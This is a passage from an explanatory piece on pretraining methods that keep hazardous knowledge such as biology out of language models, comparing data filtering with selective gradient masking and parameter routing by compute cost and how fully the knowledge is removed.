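Filtering takes the least computation for a single model. The main addition is running the classifier, and the model can use the freed training steps for other text. In the Wikipedia experiment, selective gradient masking reduced general knowledge by an amount equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation, and over-flagging requires a larger model to make up for lost text. Filtering loses its advantage if a developer wants several versions, because each needs a separate training run. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, filtering took five runs, while their modular model took about as much computation as one. REX avoids repeating pretraining, which matters most for developers who already have a large model.

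Filtering is the only one of these approaches that never produces a model with the unwanted knowledge, apart from whatever the classifier missed. With routing, the model has the knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved parameters, so anyone who steals the complete model gets it. The developer can also keep the complete model for vetted users such as vaccine researchers.

Keeping the model useful before deletion makes the removal less thorough. In the standard Wikipedia setup, selective gradient masking left the model poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few parameters could learn from the biology articles. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. But the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%, less than either filter achieved.
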